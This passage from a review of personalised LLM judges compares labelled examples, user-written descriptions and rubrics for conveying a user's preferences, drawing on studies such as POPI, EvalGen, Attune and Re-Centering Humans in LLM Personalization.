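The test can eliminate many bad guesses when there are thousands of pairs, but it may eliminate none when there are only three. For the user who picked three short, blunt answers about cooking, "prefers short answers" and "prefers blunt answers" both reproduce every label, so both score 100%. *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that criteria derived from chosen and rejected answers can inherit accidental features of those answers, and length is an obvious candidate.

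Compressing examples into a summary also discards uncertainty. After those three pairs, the earlier calculation still gave bluntness a 16% chance, but the summary "prefers short answers" omits that possibility. If the user later picks a long, blunt answer, a judge with all four pairs in its prompt can reconsider, while a judge with only the summary lacks the earlier pairs it would need to do so. A summary can also omit exceptions and the position of a cut-off.

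The advantage of a description is that the user can read and correct it. Someone who labels three pairs can't tell from them that the judge has inferred a preference for short answers. If the description is "prefers short answers", a user who likes long, blunt ones can see that it is wrong and change it to "prefers blunt answers of any length". Making the same correction with examples would take several carefully chosen pairs. A description is also shorter, so each verdict uses fewer tokens, and the user can reuse it with a new judge when the old model is retired. The pairs are still worth keeping as evidence for the description.

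Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, measured how much a summary loses and whether training can prevent the loss. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, read four or eight of a user's labelled pairs and summarised the user's preferences. Another model then wrote replies for that user. GPT-4o, which knew the user's true profile, compared each reply with one that the same model had written without any information about the user, so a win rate of 50% means the information didn't help. The three datasets cover explanations for readers at five levels of education (ELIX), media reviews, and role-play with varied characters. The table gives the win rate with Llama 3.2 3B as the writer, then the average for eight other models.

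| Information in the prompt | Explanations | Reviews | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pairs | 49%, 63% | 53%, 63% | 35%, 43% |
| Summary by the untrained model | 47%, 56% | 58%, 54% | 39%, 48% |
| Summary by the trained model | 64%, 71% | 81%, 80% | 55%, 53% |

When the 3B model wrote the replies, neither the pairs nor the summary by an untrained model helped much. The eight other models, most of them larger, made better use of the pairs. On explanations and reviews, they did worse with the untrained model's summary than with the pairs, because compressing the pairs into a summary lost useful information. The loss depends on which model writes the summary. On explanations, summaries by an untrained 90-billion-parameter Llama did about as well as the pairs (64% to 63%).

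Training the summarising model more than made up for the loss. Chen and colleagues rewarded the model whenever its summary made the writing model more likely to prefer the reply the user had chosen. The summaries for explanations shrank from 536 tokens to 53, compared with 3,175 for the raw pairs. Untrained summaries of about 79 tokens did no better than long ones, so brevity wasn't the reason for the improvement. The trained summaries were more specific. For a user with the profile of a child, one described a preference for "child-centric language and simple definitions".

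The result is less encouraging for atypical users. Training used 20,000 users per dataset, and in two of the three datasets the users differ in only a few ways, such as level of education, so the model learns to detect those differences. If a user differs in some other way, such as wanting explanations with no analogies, the summary may report an education level instead. On role-play, where the characters were more varied, the trained summaries barely beat no information. The main test also measures writing replies rather than judging them, although a second measure closer to judging gave a similar ranking on explanations. On that measure, adding the trained summary shifted the model's probabilities towards the user's chosen reply in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for the raw pairs and for the untrained summary.

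*Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) applies the same idea to judges by training a model to turn each user's history into a rubric.

### Why statements won in one study and lost in another

Yuan and colleagues found that a one-sentence statement of what the user wants beat ten examples. Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on real users' choices and found that examples improved accuracy, while a written persona alone did slightly worse than giving the judge neither. The two results are compatible because Yuan and colleagues wrote a statement they knew to be correct, whereas a model guessed SynthesizeMe's persona from a handful of choices.

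A correct statement of the principle changed 71% of the GPT-4o choices that should have changed, and examples changed at most 40%. Suppose that a model guesses the right principle with probability r and that a wrong guess changes none of these choices. The guessed description then changes 0.71r of them, which is more than examples changed only if r is above 56%. A vague description, such as one that calls the user thoughtful and balanced, counts as a wrong guess because it would fit almost anybody.

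A summariser can pass that mark for most users and still fail the atypical ones. For example, most people who pick three short, blunt answers may want short answers, so the guess "prefers short answers" is usually right, but it is wrong for everyone who picked them for their bluntness.

Other work also suggests that models are poor at guessing what a person would have written. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had Qwen3-14B write criteria for grading answers to medical questions. The model's criteria matched physicians' criteria poorly, but they matched better when the prompt included rubrics for similar questions. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) used rubrics as rewards in training, and human-written rubrics often did significantly better than rubrics written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

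A description written by the user falls between the experimenter's perfect statement and the model's guess. The PRISM participants wrote such descriptions, and in *P-GenRM* adding them raised o3's accuracy by about 2 points, roughly as much as SynthesizeMe's prompt did on a larger set of PRISM pairs. So the large advantage of statements seems to disappear when ordinary people describe their general tastes in advance. Their descriptions may have been too general, or their choices may have depended on things they hadn't thought to mention.

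### Choosing a form

Users who can state what they want should write it down. "Reject any split that gives me less than 60%" specifies a threshold that three labelled splits would leave unclear. Naming a concept also helps when the judge can already apply it. Kwon and colleagues' judge identified outcomes that fit a named idea of fairness far more often than chance. But the judge has to apply the name the way the user intends. A user who asks for "fair" splits and means 60% for themselves should give the number.

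Some users have a cut-off they can't state. Labelling a few well-chosen offers narrows it to a small range, and the user may well then recognise the rule as 60%. Once the user states that number, the judge no longer needs to infer it from examples. A cut-off that nobody can reduce to a number, such as how blunt is too blunt, is better shown with examples on both sides of the line.

Examples should work better than a description for a style that is hard to put into words, but there is little direct evidence for this. The evidence is mainly SynthesizeMe's result, and the description compared with the examples there was a guess. It seems safest to use pairs of examples that differ only in style and to add any reason the user can give, even a partial one.

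When a model has a strong default that conflicts with what the user wants, stating the rule tends to work better than giving examples, because one example may do almost nothing and ten may leave the default in place more than half the time. A stated rule can also fail, as Si and colleagues' instruction about punctuation marks usually did. A user with an unusual preference therefore has good reason to state the rule and then give several diagnostic examples that apply it.

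Labelling a split of money takes seconds, so a user can label ten offers and keep them out of the prompt to test a description. If the description gives the wrong verdict on 30% of offers, labelling ten random offers has a 97% chance of exposing at least one error. If it is wrong on 10%, the chance is 65%. Testing is worth the effort even for a confident user, since people's criteria can change once they start grading.

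When each outcome is a long report, labeling one may take an hour. Detailed rubrics also take a long time to write. The benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built took over 2,800 hours of work, or about 28 hours for each research question. A user can instead start with a short description and run the judge with and without it. The description matters for the reports on which the two verdicts differ, so those are worth reading and labeling first.

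## Studies of people who supply examples and criteria

Testing a description against labelled outcomes only works if the user applies the same standard when writing the description and labelling the outcomes. Most of the experiments so far avoided this problem by giving the judge a finished set of examples or a finished rubric. In a few studies, participants produced the examples or rubric during the study, and many of them changed their standards as they worked.

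### Criteria that change during grading

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool for checking a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as a short Python program or as a prompt for a judge. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the version of each check that best matches the grades.

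Nine practitioners who had built products with language models each tried it for up to 40 minutes. GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets, and the participants had to produce a set of checks for its answers.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing ones. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two of the five began by requiring every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's output, they wanted to require this only of most names.

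A rubric written before the user has seen any outputs can lack a criterion or set a cut-off in the wrong place. Both participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria found this useful. Another participant, who hadn't done this, thought the tool should require everyone to look at 20 outputs first.

Drift also makes early labels unreliable. In the earlier calculation for the 60% user, if the user labelled one of the three diagnostic examples under a standard they later abandoned, and that label points the other way, the probability of the user's rule drops from 97.5% to 32%. Labels near the user's cut-off are the most likely to be outdated, and a judge needs those labels to locate the cut-off.

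Several participants went back and corrected their grades, but one twice graded an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades. Labels like these look reliable but reflect a standard the user no longer holds. Rereading the first few labels after finishing a batch is worthwhile. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for people who report on judges, includes questions about whether they changed the criteria after tuning the judge and how they decided when to stop.

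People's criteria might settle if they had more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model would produce different outputs. But the sessions were too short to show whether criteria would settle. The researchers also chose the task, and few people have firm views about names in tweets. Someone who already insists on 60% of the sum may change their criteria less.

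Participants' ratings of whether the checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4. Some of the mismatch came from ambiguous wording. For example, two participants had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore any name in a hashtag and the other only wanted the symbol removed, but both got a check that looks for the symbol. More grades could not have helped the first participant, because grades are only used to choose among the checks GPT-4 has written, and none of them matched what that participant meant.

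### Labels, questions or a written description

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, compared several ways of conveying a preference to GPT-4. Their 388 participants had five minutes each. The subjects were which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. Each person used one of six methods:

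- labelling random articles
- labelling articles selected for variety
- writing a paragraph about their preferences
- labelling cases that GPT-4 invented
- answering yes/no questions from GPT-4
- answering open questions from GPT-4

(Only the article task had a ready supply of cases to label, so the bread and email tasks used just the last four methods.)

Participants then labelled new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their answers. The main score was how much more probability GPT-4 gave to a person's actual answer than it did with no information about that person. The score covered the whole five minutes, so methods that raised this probability sooner scored higher.

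On articles, open questions did significantly better than labelling existing articles. Yes/no questions beat the written paragraph on all three subjects, though the difference on stealing bread could be chance. The paper shows the sizes of these differences only in charts. On email addresses, predictions were slightly worse with the paragraph than with no information, though this might be noise. GPT-4 asked the user something in three of the methods, and only one of these, labelling invented cases, significantly improved predictions about email addresses. Examples can therefore work well when they are chosen to be informative.

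The published version of the study, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), reports that open questions significantly outperformed the existing methods on the tasks about articles and email addresses and matched them on the one about stealing bread. Questions did better than an unaided paragraph in both versions, but it is less clear which kind of question is best.

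Participants also rated how mentally demanding their method was. Labelling cases and answering yes/no questions generally seemed easier than writing a paragraph, although each participant tried only one method. However, five minutes of labelling existing articles gave GPT-4 less information than five minutes of answering open questions.

The people who wrote paragraphs overestimated how well those paragraphs covered their preferences. On a seven-point scale, their average rating of this coverage fell from 5.3 before they saw the test cases to 3.9 afterwards for preferences about articles, and from 5.4 to 4.8 for preferences about stealing bread. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk and then accepted one ending in .edu. This resembles the drift that Shankar and colleagues saw, and it may be why the PRISM participants' descriptions of their own preferences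 helped so little.

Li and colleagues checked that their participants differed. The answers to a test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about what a yes/no question has when 77% of people give the same answer. The researchers did not report separately on the people who often gave the minority answer. They also repeated the experiment with GPT-4 playing the participants. The methods that worked best for these simulated people were generally the best for real ones on articles and email addresses, but not on stealing bread, so results from simulated users may not hold for real people's moral preferences.

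### How many labels people give

The EvalGen participants who graded first gave 5 to 10 grades before moving on. Later, some people stopped after 10 grades, and others continued for up to ten minutes.

Experts gave even fewer examples in *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), a study of a newer tool called Attune. The tool scores records such as essays or descriptions of injured patients. GPT-4.1 compares pairs of records and gives reasons, which Attune turns into criteria. Attune then finds the scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. Eight experts from healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation worked with it for 35 to 40 minutes, and each labelled only three to eight records.

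A set of labels this small may well include no diagnostic example. EvalGen's results show the limits of a small set of grades. With 16 graded outputs, its checks caught 73% of bad product descriptions but also rejected 39% of good ones. On summaries of medical calls, they caught 33% of bad ones and rejected 10% of good ones.

The experts using Attune rarely returned to the criteria after checking them once, which seems to conflict with criteria drift. But Attune had derived the criteria from the records before the experts saw them. Five experts added criteria, and five deleted some. The experts then spent most of the session adjusting scores and rules. People's criteria may drift less if they start from ones that already reflect the outcomes, though a study of eight people working on different tasks can't establish that.

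### Storing a reviewer's corrections

A system can also collect labels while the judge is in use. When a reviewer overrules a verdict, the system stores the outcome with the corrected label and adds it to later prompts. ALLURE, a 2023 method described in *RubricCraft* (2026), similarly looks for cases where the judge departs significantly from annotated data and adds them to the examples in the judge's prompt.

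One EvalGen participant, looking at a table of results, also wanted to put the good and bad outputs into the judge's prompt. EvalGen used grades only to choose between checks. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes a tool that focuses on the criteria instead. Users test and rewrite the criteria until they are satisfied, then apply them to a larger dataset.

Every correction is a diagnostic example as long as the prompt contains nothing about the user, and the reviewer does no extra work.

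But a store that contains only corrections can have several of the faults described earlier. If the judge is too lenient for this user, every correction will be a No, and the labels will be lopsided. The corrected outcomes may also share a surface feature, especially if they all come from one project. Adding some verdicts that the reviewer checked and confirmed would help with both problems. A verdict that nobody corrected shouldn't count as confirmed, because the reviewer may never have read it. Criteria drift can also make old corrections conflict with new ones, and dating each correction would make these conflicts easier to find.

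Chopra and colleagues simulated corrections to measure their value. They compared Attune with GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites the scoring prompt based on the mistakes the prompt produces. They gave each one either the dataset's official scoring rules or one correctly scored record for every possible score. The table shows the share of records given exactly the right score.

| Records and method | No feedback | One example per score | Official rules |
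|---|---|---|---|
| Injured patients, rewritten prompt | 36% | 46% | 78% |
| Injured patients, Attune | 60% | 63% | 86% |
| Essays, rewritten prompt | 12% | 31% | 41% |
| Essays, Attune | 18% | 43% | 58% |
| Product relevance, rewritten prompt | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Product relevance, Attune | 56% | 57% | 62% |

Rules beat examples in every row, just as a correct statement usually beat examples in the direct comparisons. The examples helped most on essays, where both methods were nearly always wrong at first, and hardly at all on products. Attune's gain of 3 points on patients may mean very little, because there were only 86 patients and the tool fixes the score of each corrected record. If the four corrected patients count towards the result, they could account for about 2 of the 3 points.

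Attune recalculates the other scores around the fixed ones, and GEPA uses the examples to improve its instructions, with 25 more scored records to check them. Neither method puts the examples directly into a judge's prompt, so the results are only indirect evidence for using a store of corrections as examples. Better evidence would come from following a real reviewer for some weeks and running the judge on new outcomes with and without the stored corrections.

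### Ratings of personalised answers

Even judges with good information about a user may disagree with people about which answer suits that user. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, tested this with facts about users drawn from real chat logs. Five models answered requests with and without these facts. Three annotators then compared the two answers, giving a separate rating for each relevant fact, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one), for a total of 1,101 ratings.

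The same five models also acted as judges. The table compares their ratings with the annotators' average, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two sets of ratings put the answers in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.376 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.362 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.312 |
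| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.182 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.111 |
| People | 3.18 | – |

(The paper's text says the commercial models did better than the open ones, but Llama, an open model, ranks first in its figures.) Reward models trained on the human ratings did no better, at about 0.3.

The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325, so the best judges might seem as good as a person. The comparison is uneven, however, because the judges were measured against an average of three people, which is less noisy than one person's ratings. If each rating combines a shared opinion with independent noise, and r is the correlation between two annotators, a fourth annotator should correlate with the average of the other three at about

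3r / √(3 + 6r)

With r at 0.325, another person would score 0.44, and a judge that perfectly predicted the annotators' shared opinion would score about 0.77. By this rough estimate, the best judges do somewhat worse than another person would, and the judges' ratings still miss much of what the annotators agree on.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the judges' ratings are too high. Every judge gave higher ratings on average than people, who rated 54.6% of the personalised answers as no better than the generic ones. Llama's ranking of the answers was closest to people's, but its ratings were the most inflated, so a yes/no judge based on it would need a cut-off well above 3.

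The judges also marked too much of the information as relevant. People thought that about 20% of the facts about a user should affect the answer to a given request, while the models marked 40% to 60% as relevant. Average kappa was 0.426 between two people, 0.597 between two models and 0.300 between a person and a model. As in the experiment by Han and Kim, agreement among judges was a poor sign of agreement with people. Training a small Qwen3 model on people's majority labels did help here, raising the share of its "relevant" verdicts that people agreed with from 27% to 61%.

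These judges received facts about the user rather than labelled examples, and the annotators judged on behalf of strangers. Zhang and colleagues say that the user should ideally rate the answers. They chose their annotators partly for self-consistency but report agreement only between people, so it remains unknown how often one person would label the same answer differently on another day.

The researchers also chose annotators in a way that made unusual standards less likely to appear in the data. Seven people took part in a trial round on relevance. The researchers dropped two whose share of yes answers was far from the others', then kept three of the remaining five who agreed with each other moderately well. This is a reasonable way to exclude careless work, but it can also exclude a careful person with an atypical preference. Kwon and colleagues' pilot, in which ten people rated agents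 trained on their own examples, comes closer to testing a judge for such a person.
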